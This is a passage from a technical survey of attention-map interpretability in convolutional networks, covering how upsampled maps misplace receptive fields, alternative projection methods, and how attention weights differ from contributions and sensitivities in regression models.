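Training can also make a position's activation vector less sensitive to where a feature lies within its receptive field. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* that many kernels in trained image classifiers become more uniform and so average over neighbouring cells. In a simplified one-dimensional task, they showed that a layer's sensitivity to small shifts of the input falls as its effective receptive field grows, in inverse proportion to the square of the field's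 size when the stride is 1, and to the size itself when the stride equals the kernel length. A position in such a network might have almost the same activation vector, and get almost the same weight, whether a feature lies at the centre of its field or several pixels to one side. Discarding location is less useful for steering than for classification, but Tomasini and colleagues did not test a steering network.

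### Shifted maps and non-overlapping convolutions

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out how far upsampling moves a highlight away from the pixels that produced it. Their formula covers one convolution without padding. For an input of width $W$, a kernel of length $L$ and a stride of $S$, the displacement along one axis is

$$D = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

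where $m$ is the index of the cell and $l$ is the distance of the feature from the left edge of the kernel's window.

Suppose the input is 84 pixels wide, the kernel 8 and the stride 4. The layer then has 20 cells, numbered 0 to 19. For the last cell, with $l = 0$, the fraction $(S-L)/W$ is −0.048, the first bracket is −0.05 and $D$ is 76 × −0.05 = −3.8. The kernel's window for this cell starts at pixel 76, but stretching 20 cells over 84 pixels makes each cell 4.2 pixels wide, so the last one starts at 79.8 and the highlight is 3.8 pixels too far right. This error is zero at the left edge and grows steadily across the image.

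Padding removes the stretching in the driving network, because its 20 columns of 8 pixels each exactly cover the 160 pixels. The constant offset of 3.5 pixels remains.

Overlapping windows cause another difficulty, which Pham and Cangelosi call the one-to-many problem. Several windows can contain the same object, so it can produce several bright cells, or a single bright cell to one side of it. They compared their maps with those of Mott and colleagues' Atari model, and in Space Invaders they saw highlights on the enemies shifted to the top left in one map and to the bottom left in another. The shifts could differ because queries match different windows around the same object. The formula alone can't explain the difference, since all the maps come from the same convolutional layers and are stretched in the same way. Some of the shifts may not be errors, as Mott and colleagues found that attention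 beside an object was sometimes useful to the model.

If the stride equals the kernel length, the windows don't overlap and both terms of the formula are zero. Pham and Cangelosi's Interpretable Feature Extractor uses this fact by starting with non-overlapping convolutions. Two small fully connected layers and a softmax then compute one weight per position. The model multiplies each activation vector by its weight, keeps the full grid, and passes the result to overlapping convolutions. These later layers can mix positions freely because the model has already computed the weights.

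They trained this model for 50 million frames on each of 57 Atari games. The scores are percentages of human performance. The first column is probably the mean and the second the median, since a few very high scores usually pull the mean on Atari far above the median. The published table labels the columns the other way round.

| Model | Probable mean | Probable median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attention | 922% | 140% |
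| Attention over overlapping convolutions | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping convolutions only | 896% | 134% |
| Full Interpretable Feature Extractor | 944% | 157% |

The full model performs about as well as ordinary attention, while the version without the later overlapping layers does worse. Pham and Cangelosi blame this on a loss of "parameter sharing", but a non-overlapping convolution still uses the same kernel at every position. A more likely cause is that the edges of the windows cut objects into pieces, which an overlapping layer can put back together.

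Their only evidence that the maps are better is visual inspection. They report that the masks are clear and accurate in all 57 games, and say that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists. The geometric argument is sound without one, because a cell that depends on 64 pixels can't contain information from elsewhere. But they did not measure whether the maps also agree better with what drives the agent's actions.

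For the driving camera, one layer with 8×8 kernels and a stride of 8 would also turn an 80×160 image into a 10×20 grid, and each weight would refer to exactly the block drawn for it. But the network would have to compute its weights from isolated 8×8 patches, which might be too small to distinguish a lane line from a crack in the road.

### Painting the receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues keep the overlapping layers but change how matches are drawn on the image. Their image classifiers contain prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent part of an object, such as a bird's head. The classifier compares every position with each prototype and uses the highest similarity. To show what matched, researchers usually upsample the grid of similarities and draw a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest values. In most of these classifiers, however, the average receptive field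 is the entire image.

The PixPNet model takes its activation vectors from layers with smaller receptive fields. To draw a map, it starts from a blank image and paints each position's similarity over that position's exact receptive field. Where fields overlap, it keeps the highest value.

One test of this kind of map starts with an image of random noise and restores the original pixels, beginning with those that are brightest in the map. A good map should bring back the prototype's original similarity score after only a few pixels. The test used ten networks and photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the percentage of pixels needed for four of the networks.

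| Network and layer | Average receptive field | Painting | Upsampling | Relevance propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 7.0% | 35.5% | – |
| VGG19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 21.4% | 99.9% | – |
| ResNet-18, second block | 15.4% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100% |

Painting did better than upsampling in all ten networks. The VGG19 layer is a useful comparison for the driving network, where each position's receptive field covers an average of 21% of the image, excluding padding.

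The 99.9% figure exaggerates the difference, though. The best-matching position depends only on its receptive field, so painting is guaranteed to recover the full score once that field is restored. Upsampling has no such guarantee, and a few missing pixels at the edge of the field can delay full recovery until the end. The area under the recovery curve, which also counts partial recovery, was 0.94 for painting and 0.80 for upsampling on the same VGG19 layer. Painting is still clearly better, but upsampling evidently restored much of the score well before the last pixel.

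Smaller receptive fields also reduce accuracy somewhat. The classifier's accuracy was 72.9% when the average field covered 8% of the image, 77.1% when it covered 23%, and 80.1% when it covered 70%.

Painting needs one change to work with attention pooling. Carmichael and colleagues take the maximum where receptive fields overlap because their classifier takes the maximum over positions, but attention pooling adds positions together. Adding the overlapping weights would match the model better, but it would make the centre brighter simply because more fields overlap there. If all 200 weights in the driving network were equal, the total for a pixel near the middle would include up to 64 of them, and the total for one in the bottom-right corner only 9. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of fields that contain it would fix this.

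### Changing the image outside the highlight

If a position depends only on the region highlighted for it, changes outside that region should not affect it. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on classifiers with prototypes. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity, upsampled its similarity map and drew a box around the map's brightest 10% of pixels. They then used 40 gradient steps to search for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible.

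On the bird photographs, the similarity in the standard model, ProtoPNet, fell by 23.7% on average even though nothing inside the box had changed. The box also moved, with an average location change (one minus the overlap between the old and new boxes) of 24.0%. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

Sacha and colleagues then tried to remove the problem through training. Their method passes each training image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and the loss penalises differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise.

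| ProtoPNet on bird photographs | Fall in similarity | Location change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random rectangles only | 5.0% | 16.7% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Rectangles and strongest penalty | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The second pass adds about 40% to the training time, whereas the rectangles add almost none. On photographs of cars, however, the rectangles alone made almost no difference, with similarity falling by 28.3% with them and 28.4% without. Adding the strongest penalty reduced the drop to 1.3%.

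The size of the receptive field limits what can interfere with a position, but how much does interfere depends on the rest of the model and has to be measured. ProtoPNet and another model, TesNet, used the same ResNet-34 layers, yet TesNet's similarity fell by only 3.4% before any special training. Sacha and colleagues suspect the reason is how TesNet measures similarity, since removing its special training penalties made little difference. A third model, ProtoPool, barely improved with the new training, which reduced its location change only from 31.8% to 30.0%.

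These are worst-case figures, because the test searches for the most damaging changes. Ordinary variation in the background might do much less.

The test could be adapted to attention in a regression model by altering the image outside a block and trying to change the score of the position whose weight is drawn on that block. It would have to use the score before softmax. Otherwise the search could lower the weight just by raising the scores of other positions, even if the convolutions didn't overlap.

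### Choosing a projection

Projecting the weights with gradients takes account of the particular image. Luo and colleagues' procedure finds the pixels that affect one position by setting the gradient to 1 there and 0 everywhere else, then passing it back through the layers. Multiplying each position's result by its attention weight and adding the products would give a map in pixels. This takes up to 200 backward passes for the driving network. A single backward pass on the weighted sum takes less computation, but positive and negative gradients can cancel.

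Gradient maps can also contain patterns unrelated to the image. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels in trained networks and traced it to kernels of odd length with a stride of 2. A kernel of length 5 that moves two pixels at a time covers every other column three times and the columns in between twice. The first three layers of the driving network use this kernel length and stride.

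Relevance propagation instead starts with a score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, according to fixed rules, until it reaches the pixels. In Carmichael and colleagues' test, it did much better than upsampling on ResNet-18 and slightly worse on ResNet-50. The software they used supports only ResNets, because the rules have to suit each type of layer.

More recent methods train a separate network to enlarge the feature map, using the original image as a guide. In *JAFAR*, Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025) compute a query for each output pixel from the image's colours and textures, and use attention to mix the vectors of the coarse grid. They tested the method on Grad-CAM maps from a vision transformer classifier, not on attention weights from a convolutional network. It scored 73.3 on a combined measure of map quality, compared with 61.7 for bilinear upsampling.

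Most of that gain comes from one component, which improves when maps highlight a smaller area. The component closest to measuring faithfulness is the loss of confidence when the classifier is given only the highlighted parts, and it improved only from 19.0% to 17.4%. If JAFAR had the same value as bilinear upsampling on the area component, its combined score would have been about 62.5.

An image-guided map gets its crisp edges from the photograph. If a coarse weight covers both a car and the road beside it, the upsampler may trace the car's outline perfectly even though the network was using the road. This makes the map more plausible but possibly less faithful. *AnyUp* (2025) shows that upsampling with unrestricted attention can also draw on distant, unrelated objects, so it limits attention to a local window.

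| Method | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upsampling | Each weight belongs to the block beneath it | Almost none |
| Image-guided upsampling | Boundaries in the weights follow boundaries in the image | Training another network |
| Receptive-field painting | Any pixel in the field may matter as much as any other | Little computation, but a very coarse map |
| Gradients | The effect of tiny changes shows which pixels a position used | One or many backward passes, and noisier maps |
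| Relevance propagation | The rules for dividing a score reflect the calculation | One backward pass, and rules for every type of layer |
| Non-overlapping convolutions | The network can choose its weights from separate patches | Designing and training a new model |

For a quick look at the driving network, a reasonable compromise is to place each weight at the true centre of its receptive field and blur it with a Gaussian as wide as the measured effective field. This is close to what Kim and Canny did, but they chose the width of the blur for its appearance. The map would be blurrier than most published ones and would represent its resolution more accurately. If a decision depends on whether the network used a particular object, gradients or a direct test on the image would be better.

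### Spectra and sequences

Araujo and colleagues derive their formulas for one-dimensional signals and apply them to each axis of an image separately, so the same formulas work for spectra, sound clips and DNA sequences. The mismatch is smaller with only one axis. Drawing a 61-pixel receptive field as 8 pixels understates its length by a factor of about 8, compared with a factor of about 58 for area in an image.

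Displacement can still be serious. Suppose a network reads 1,000 letters of DNA through a convolution of length 15, a pooling step that keeps the maximum of every 4 cells, a convolution of length 5 and another pooling step of 4, all without padding. Its feature map has 60 positions, spaced 16 letters apart, and each can depend on 46 letters. Stretching the 60 weights over 1,000 letters puts the first one about 14 letters too early and the last one about 25 letters too late. Many of the patterns where proteins bind to DNA are shorter than these shifts, so the map could highlight the wrong pattern. Placing each weight with the formula for the centre avoids the error.

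The formulas give the centre and ends of each field in samples. If a spectrum's measurements aren't evenly spaced in wavelength, each of these positions has to be converted to a wavelength individually. The conversion would be pointless for Barbosa and colleagues' network, where a position can depend on any wavelength.

An attention map can greatly overstate its resolution even when it needs no upsampling. Sequence models often use dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the samples that a kernel reads. With a dilation of $\alpha$, a kernel of length $k$ spans $\alpha(k-1)+1$ samples, and that number replaces $k$ in the recursion. Ten layers with kernels of length 3, a stride of 1 and dilations that double from 1 to 512 produce one attention weight per letter if they use enough padding, but each weight's activation vector can depend on 2,047 letters.

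## Attention weight, contribution and sensitivity in a regression model

An attention weight is only a position's share of a weighted average, even if the map places every weight over exactly the right pixels. How far a position moves the prediction also depends on its value vector and on what later layers do with that vector.

In the simplest case, the readout (the step from the pooled vector to the prediction) is a single linear layer with parameters $w$ and $b$, as in the regression version of Jetley and colleagues' classifier. Multiplying each value vector by $w$ first gives every position one number, $c_i = w \cdot v_i$, and the prediction becomes

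$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i a_i c_i$$

Unlike the weight, $c_i$ can be negative and is in the unit of the prediction. If position $i$ had all the weight, the network would predict $b + c_i$. In effect, attention pooling averages the predictions the network would make from each position alone.

### An example with three positions

Suppose the output is a steering-wheel angle in degrees, positive to the right. Position 1 covers empty road, position 2 a lane line close by on the left, and position 3 a kerb on the right. The attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the readout numbers are 0, 4 and −3, so the prediction is $b + 0.9$.

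| Position | Weight $a_i$ | Readout $c_i$ | Contribution $a_i c_i$ | Slope with its score | Prediction without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (empty road) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | $b + 2.25$ |
| 2 (lane line) | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.93 | $b - 0.43$ |
| 3 (kerb) | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.39 | $b + 1.33$ |

The slope is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the position's score $s_i$, the number that goes into the softmax:

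$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(c_i - m), \qquad m = \sum_j a_j c_j$$

Here the current average $m$ is 0.9. Raising one position's score takes weight away from the others, so the prediction rises if that position's $c_i$ is above $m$ and falls if it is below. For position 1 the slope is 0.6 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.54.

Position 1 has the highest weight but adds nothing to the prediction, so setting its weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged has no effect. However, the remaining weights then sum to 0.4, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1. If the other two are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, the prediction rises to $b + 2.25$, because the weight on the empty road was reducing the effect of the lane line.

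In general, removing a position and rescaling the remaining weights changes the prediction by minus the position's slope divided by $1 - a_i$, which is 1.35 degrees for position 1 and −1.33 degrees for position 2. So position 1 ranks first by weight, last by size of contribution, second by slope and narrowly first by size of the effect of removal. All four rankings are correct, but an engineer who asks whether the network "uses" the empty road could get any of them as an answer.

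If $c_i$ goes up by 1 and the weights stay fixed, the prediction goes up by exactly $a_i$. The attention weight is therefore the prediction's sensitivity to the hidden number $c_i$, not to the image.

Many networks have further nonlinear layers between the pooling and the output. A position's effect then depends on the other positions, and no exact $c_i$ exists. One remedy is to apply these layers to each position separately before combining the results. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) compares two classifiers of tissue slides, which are so large that the models process them in patches. The standard version pools the patch vectors and then classifies the result. The additive version multiplies each patch's vector by its attention weight and classifies each patch separately, so every patch has its own contribution.

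*No negatives needed* (2025) takes a similar approach to tumour detection by regression. The researchers make a prediction for each patch before any pooling and display these predictions as a map of $c_i$. If attention pooling follows, such a map can mislead in a different way. In the steering example, the kerb would look three-quarters as strong as the lane line, although its contribution is only a quarter as large.

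### Positions that push up and positions that push down

The habit of reading attention weights as evidence comes largely from slide classifiers like these. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse et al., 2018) presented attention pooling as giving insight into how much each instance, such as a patch, contributes to the label of the whole. This makes some sense when a slide counts as positive because some of its patches contain tumour. The evidence is then mostly for "tumour" rather than against it, so a heavily weighted patch will often be one that supports that label.

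Recent work is sceptical of attention weights as explanations even for classifiers. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) holds that attention maps fail to represent how these models decide. *GCE-MIL* (2026) attributes this to training, which optimises the weights for accurate classification but does not reward them for being good evidence.

Regression makes the problem worse because some parts of the image normally raise the output while others lower it, and attention weights have no sign to show which. Swapping the signs of the readout numbers for the lane line and the kerb would make the car turn the other way without changing the attention map.

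*CAR-MIL* (2026) trains a slide classifier to produce a second, counterfactual attention map, which shows the regions whose reweighting would challenge the prediction. A steering angle could change in either direction, further right or further left, so this approach would need a map for each. The slopes in the table already separate the two directions. More weight on the lane line would turn the car further right, and more weight on the road or the kerb would turn it less.

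*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies guaranteed explanations for models that add up separate functions of small groups of inputs. A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation of a regression output if the prediction stays within a tolerance $\delta$ however the other inputs vary. Verifying this takes two checks, one on the largest possible rise in the prediction and one on the largest possible fall, whereas a classifier needs only one check, on the margin of the decision.

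Suppose the engineer holds the weights and the lane line fixed and lets $c_1$ vary between −2 and 2 and $c_3$ between −3 and 3. The prediction can then rise by 1.8 degrees but fall by only 1.2, because the kerb is already at its lowest value. With a tolerance of 1.5 degrees, the lane line would pass one check and fail the other.

### What a contribution is measured from

The empty road's contribution of zero depends on an arbitrary feature of the network. Adding 5 to every $c_i$ and subtracting 5 from $b$ leaves the prediction the same for every possible image, because the weights sum to one and the average therefore rises by exactly 5. The readout numbers become 5, 9 and 2, and the contributions become 3.0, 2.7 and 0.2, so the empty road now contributes the most. Zeroing its weight without rescaling the others would now lower the prediction by 3 degrees.

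These two networks have the same training error, so which one training produces is largely a matter of chance. The slopes and the effects of removal with rescaling are the same in both.

What has changed is the reference value. Contributions of the form $a_i c_i$ add up to $\hat{y} - b$, so they explain why the prediction differs from $b$, whatever $b$ happens to be. It is better to choose a reference value $r$ openly and define

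$$R_i = a_i\,(b + c_i - r)$$

These contributions add up to $\hat{y} - r$, and they are the same for both networks. The formula has the same structure as the one Letzgus and colleagues give for a linear model, where each input variable's contribution is the model's sensitivity to it times its distance from a reference point. Sensitivity analysis uses only the sensitivity, so for a linear model it gives the same result for every data point, whereas the contributions differ between data points.

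If $b$ is zero, the three positions give these contributions:

| Question | Reference value | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why not straight ahead? | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Why not 5 degrees left? | −5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Why not 5 degrees right? | 5 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −4.1 |

The empty road's own prediction is to drive straight, so it doesn't explain why the car isn't going straight ahead, but it does explain much of why the car isn't turning sharply. The lane line's own prediction is 4 degrees, so its contribution has opposite signs when the output is compared with 0 degrees and with 5 degrees.

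Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. If the price is measured from zero, the bidders share the credit roughly equally. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's effect over every order of joining, gives them 650 and 450. If the seller would have kept the item for anything under 1,000, the price is measured from 1,000 instead, and the first bidder alone gets credit for the extra 100.

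Not all explanation methods adapt to a new reference value. Relevance propagation, for instance, treats constants like $b$ as unexplained, so subtracting 1,000 from the network's last constant would leave the explanation essentially unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues propose two fixes. One retrains a copy of the network on the difference from the reference value. The other rewrites the last layers so that they compute this difference from altered activations. They tested both on five small non-image datasets, using Shapley values as the standard. Compared with rescaling the original explanation, rewriting the layers reduced the error by more than 22% and retraining by 17%.

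Letzgus and colleagues then applied the second method to a convolutional network that predicts age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, every facial feature contributed to the high prediction when the reference age was 10. When it was 80, the contributions came mainly from around the eyes. For a baby in a hat, the area of the hat and hairline became more important as the reference age rose. They suggest that the network may have mistaken the hat for white hair.

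These are single photographs, but a follow-up paper, *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024), added a test that split a prediction into bands and explained each band separately. With bands 38.5 years wide, a predicted age of 82 becomes 38.5 + 38.5 + 5, and the explanation of the last part covers only what distinguishes the person from a 77-year-old. For people with predicted ages above 77, the area around the mouth contributed positively in the lowest band and negatively in the highest.

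To check this, they covered the eyes or the mouth with the same part of an average face. Covering the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, while covering the mouth raised it for many of the people. A map made relative to zero had hidden the mouth's negative contribution, because its large positive contribution in the lower bands outweighed it.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to choose the reference value deliberately and state it with every result. It describes an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a non-convolutional network predicts the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. When the reference was 0°C, the tropics and subtropics accounted for much of the prediction. When it was the average for 1850–1880, the land and the midlatitude oceans stood out. When it was 2025, the contributions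 to the 2022 prediction were small everywhere.

Higgs and colleagues also point out that methods without an explicit reference value still have an implicit one. For example, multiplying each input by its gradient uses an input of all zeros as the reference. If the researcher has standardised the data, this is the average input, which may be a sensible reference but is easy to choose without noticing.

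The average is also a reasonable default for the attention model. *Transferable XAI* (2026), which concerns linear explanations for lay users, notes that the constant term confuses people, who are told either that it is an arbitrary adjustment or that it is the prediction for an input of zero, which may be meaningless. The paper instead measures each input from its own mean. The equivalent here would be to set $r$ to the network's average prediction, so that the contributions explain what is unusual about this image.

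### Two routes from a pixel to the prediction

So far, the example has treated the weights and readout numbers as given, but both depend on the image. Changing a pixel $x$ can change what a position passes on and how much weight it gets:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x} = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x} + \sum_i a_i\,(c_i - m)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x}$$

The first sum is the effect through the values, and the second is the effect through the weights. Suppose that brightening a pixel on the empty road raises $c_1$ at a rate of 0.5 and $s_1$ at a rate of 1. The effect through the values is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the effect through the weights is −0.54. The prediction therefore falls at a rate of 0.24, although the effect through the values alone would make it rise.

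An attention map shows only $a_i$ from the equation. It doesn't show whether $c_i$ is above or below average, or how strongly the pixels affect the score or the value. If every position had the same $c_i$, the second sum would be zero, and the map could change completely without affecting the prediction. Different weights can also give the same output when the readout numbers differ. For example, weights of 0.775, 0.225 and 0 would still produce $b + 0.9$.

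The gradient describes only tiny changes. If the score of position 1 rises by 1, the prediction falls by 0.46, not by 0.54. A gradient is also not an approximate contribution. Higgs and colleagues demonstrated this on a small fully connected network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that behave chaotically, as weather does. They compared gradients with methods that weight the gradient by the input or propagate relevance. The correlation between the two kinds of score was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs included. Taking absolute values raised it to up to 0.35, which made two nearly unrelated quantities look somewhat alike.

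### Counts and totals

Because the weights are positive and sum to one, attention pooling gives what *GCE-MIL* calls a convex combination of the value vectors. In the steering example, no set of weights can take the prediction above $b + 4$ or below $b - 3$. Two lane lines that each have a readout number of 4 together contribute at most 4. This limit is fine for predicting a steering angle, but it makes cars hard to count.

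The network can still count cars without help from earlier layers, but the attention map becomes less informative. Suppose there are 200 positions, and $c_i$ is 200 at each position with a car and 0 elsewhere. If all the weights are equal, each is 1/200, so each car contributes exactly 1 and the total is correct. But the attention map is flat, so it doesn't show where the cars are.

If the network scores cars higher, so that each car gets 20 times the weight of an empty position, 10 cars together hold 51% of the weight and 20 cars hold 69%. Doubling the number of cars therefore raises the sum by only about a third. This makes the map much easier to read but the count much less accurate. A later nonlinear layer could undo the distortion, but it would have to recover the count from shares that get closer together as they approach 100%.

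The brightness of each car in the attention map also depends on how many other cars are in the picture. The same car has a weight of 0.051 in the first picture and 0.034 in the second, so an engineer comparing the two maps might wrongly conclude that the car matters less to the model's output in the second. Replacing softmax with separate gates, or summing the $c_i$ without weights, would remove this effect.

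### Activation maps that go by the name of attention

Many "attention maps" in regression papers involve no queries, keys or attention weights. They are usually made with Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation mapping that works for more kinds of network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to each cell of a feature map and averages the gradients over all positions to get one number per channel. It then multiplies each channel by its number, adds the channels together and sets negative results to zero.

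That last step suits a classifier, where the aim is to find evidence for a category, but in a regression model it removes everything that lowers the prediction. Pang, Zhou and Wang (2019) dropped it for this reason in *Interpretable deep learning for nuclear deformation in heavy ion collisions*. Their convolutional network predicted how far uranium nuclei depart from a sphere, using images that summarise many simulated collisions. They point out that both the positive and negative parts are needed to reproduce the predicted number.

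But they then turned each signed map into a mask by keeping only the cells above the map's average, which again discards the strongly negative cells. They averaged the masks over similar images, giving more influence to masks that preserved the prediction when the rest of the image was blanked out. The resulting "Regression Attention Mask" suggested that the region for head-on collisions matters only when the nuclei are strongly deformed, while the region for partly overlapping collisions appeared useful at every level of deformation. Because the masks lack signs, they can't show whether a region pushed the estimate up or down.

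Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, trained a convolutional network to predict how far a simulated sheet of glass can stretch before it breaks. They took the absolute value of each Grad-CAM cell instead of setting negative values to zero. This is better because a weak spot would presumably lower the predicted strain and could vanish from a standard map. But the resulting map doesn't distinguish a weak spot from an unusually strong one.

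Even so, for sheets that broke early, the maps' brightest area was close to the first bond to break, although the network had learned only from breaking strains, not break locations. The match was worse for sheets that stretched further before breaking. These maps came from a 4×4 grid, so they could only indicate a broad region of a 128×128 image. Finer maps, on a 32×32 grid, correlated with the local potential energy of the atoms.

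The three-position example shows how these choices differ from one another and from attention. If we apply Grad-CAM to the value vectors, the gradient at position $i$ is $a_i w$. The attention weights sum to one, so the average gradient over the three positions is $w/3$ whatever the weights are, and each cell of the map is $c_i/3$.

| Map | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
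| Attention weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Contributions relative to $b$ | 0 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Grad-CAM with signs | 0 | 1.33 | −1.00 |
| Standard Grad-CAM | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Mask of cells above the average | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM at this layer does not include the attention weights, so it greatly overstates the kerb. In a network that averages its positions before a linear readout, every weight is $1/N$ and signed Grad-CAM gives the contributions relative to $b$. If Grad-CAM were applied before the keys and values are computed, it would also include some of the effect through the weights, but this would be hard to separate out. A more direct way to get signed contributions is to multiply each weight by the prediction's gradient with respect to that weight. In this model the gradient is $c_i$, so the product is $a_i c_i$. Researchers have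 tried a related method on galaxy spectra.

A single paper can also use both meanings of "attention". Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physical parameter regression from black hole images*, built a convolutional network that estimates six quantities, such as a black hole's spin and mass, from simulated images. The network includes channel attention, with one weight per channel, as in Woo and colleagues' module. Adding only this module to a standard network raised the share of variance explained from 0.857 to 0.946 for the position angle, and from 0.936 to 0.986 for the spin.

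A channel weight is the same at every position, so it can't be drawn over the image. In their section on interpreting the attention mechanism, Wei and colleagues instead show Grad-CAM heatmaps for networks with and without attention. The bright ring around the black hole is thinner and sharper in the network with attention. The comparison shows a difference between the two trained networks, but the heatmaps don't display the attention weights.

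The looser usage extends beyond regression. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up relevance scores over objects such as the paddle and ball in the video game Pong, and call the totals an agent's attention profile. They acknowledge that such profiles can't establish on their own whether the agent uses an object, so they combine them with tests of behaviour, such as changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout and measuring how the agent plays.

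## Whether attention weights must reflect what the model uses

In the three-position steering example, the patch of empty road had the highest weight and contributed nothing. A defender of attention maps could call this contrived, and argue that the design of the network forces it to use what it weights highly. The argument has four steps:

1. The network computes its prediction only from the weighted features.
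2. A position with a weight near zero therefore adds almost nothing.
3. Each position represents its own patch of the image.
4. So patches with low weights don't matter to the prediction, and patches with high weights do.

Mott and colleagues make a similar argument for their Atari agent. They describe its attention as a bottleneck, and say that building attention into an agent gives more assurance that the highlighted regions cause its actions than other saliency analyses do. Whether the argument holds for a particular network depends on design details that the attention map doesn't show.

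### Routes around the attention

The attention step is a bottleneck if the prediction depends only on the pooled vector. Many networks have other routes to the prediction, such as a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, as in Barbosa and colleagues' spectrum network. Suppose that in a steering network the skipped activations add 12 degrees to the prediction and the pooled vector adds 0.9. The attention map then accounts for 0.9 of the 12.9 degrees, and it would look the same if the skip connection added nothing.

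Information can also reach the output through a recurrent state. In Mott and colleagues' agent, everything the LSTM receives besides the pooled vectors comes from earlier time steps, so information from the current frame has to pass through the attention. But the agent could act on an enemy it saw a second ago, and a map drawn over the current frame wouldn't show this.

How much information bypasses attention can depend on the size of the network. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, not convolutional networks, with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In each layer, a summary vector gathers information from the image patches by attention, and a skip connection adds the summary from the layer before. Lappe and Giese found that in the last layer, both contributions were substantial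 in the three smaller models, but the skip connection dominated in the largest. There, the summary was already close to its final form, and the last attention step made only small corrections. The attention map from that layer therefore shows where those corrections came from.

An engineer can find out whether her own network has a true bottleneck with a few checks:

- Trace every input to the layers after the attention step. Anything besides the pooled vector is a possible bypass, including a skip connection, a global feature vector, a recurrent state or the query.
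- Replace the pooled vector with its average over the dataset and run the network on many images. With a true bottleneck, every prediction will be the same. Any variation that remains must have come by another route.
- Hold the bypass at its average instead and leave the pooled vector alone. If the predictions barely change, the bypass exists but carries little.
- In a recurrent network, show the same frame after two different histories. A difference between the predictions comes from the past.
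- List what the query depends on. If it depends on the whole image, a region can influence the weights without receiving any weight itself.

*Attention-based Interpretable Regression of Gene Expression in Histology* (Graziani, Marini and colleagues, 2022) presents a regression model without a bypass, which estimates the activity of one gene from microscope slides of colorectal tumours. The model cuts the slides into patches, passes each one separately through a convolutional network and predicts a number for each. Its output is the attention-weighted sum of those numbers, the same calculation as in the steering example.

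### Small weights with large effects

A position adds $a_i c_i$ to the prediction, so a position with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its readout number $c_i$ is large. A position with a weight of 0.01 and a readout number of 300 adds 3 degrees, more than twice as much as the lane line did. Softmax limits the weights but not the value vectors. Scaling every value vector to the same length would limit $c_i$.

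Small weights also add up. If 190 of the 200 positions in the driving network each have a weight of 0.001, their weights make up 19% of the total, although each position would look black on the map.

For some networks, small attention weights are negligible. Mott and colleagues tested their agent on four games by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero and rescaling the rest. The agent played about as well as before, so it evidently didn't need the values from positions with small weights.

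A region with a low attention weight can still affect the output by changing the weights elsewhere. Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into frames of the game Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. That part of the water presumably had little weight before the fish was added, but the agent's behaviour depended on it being empty.

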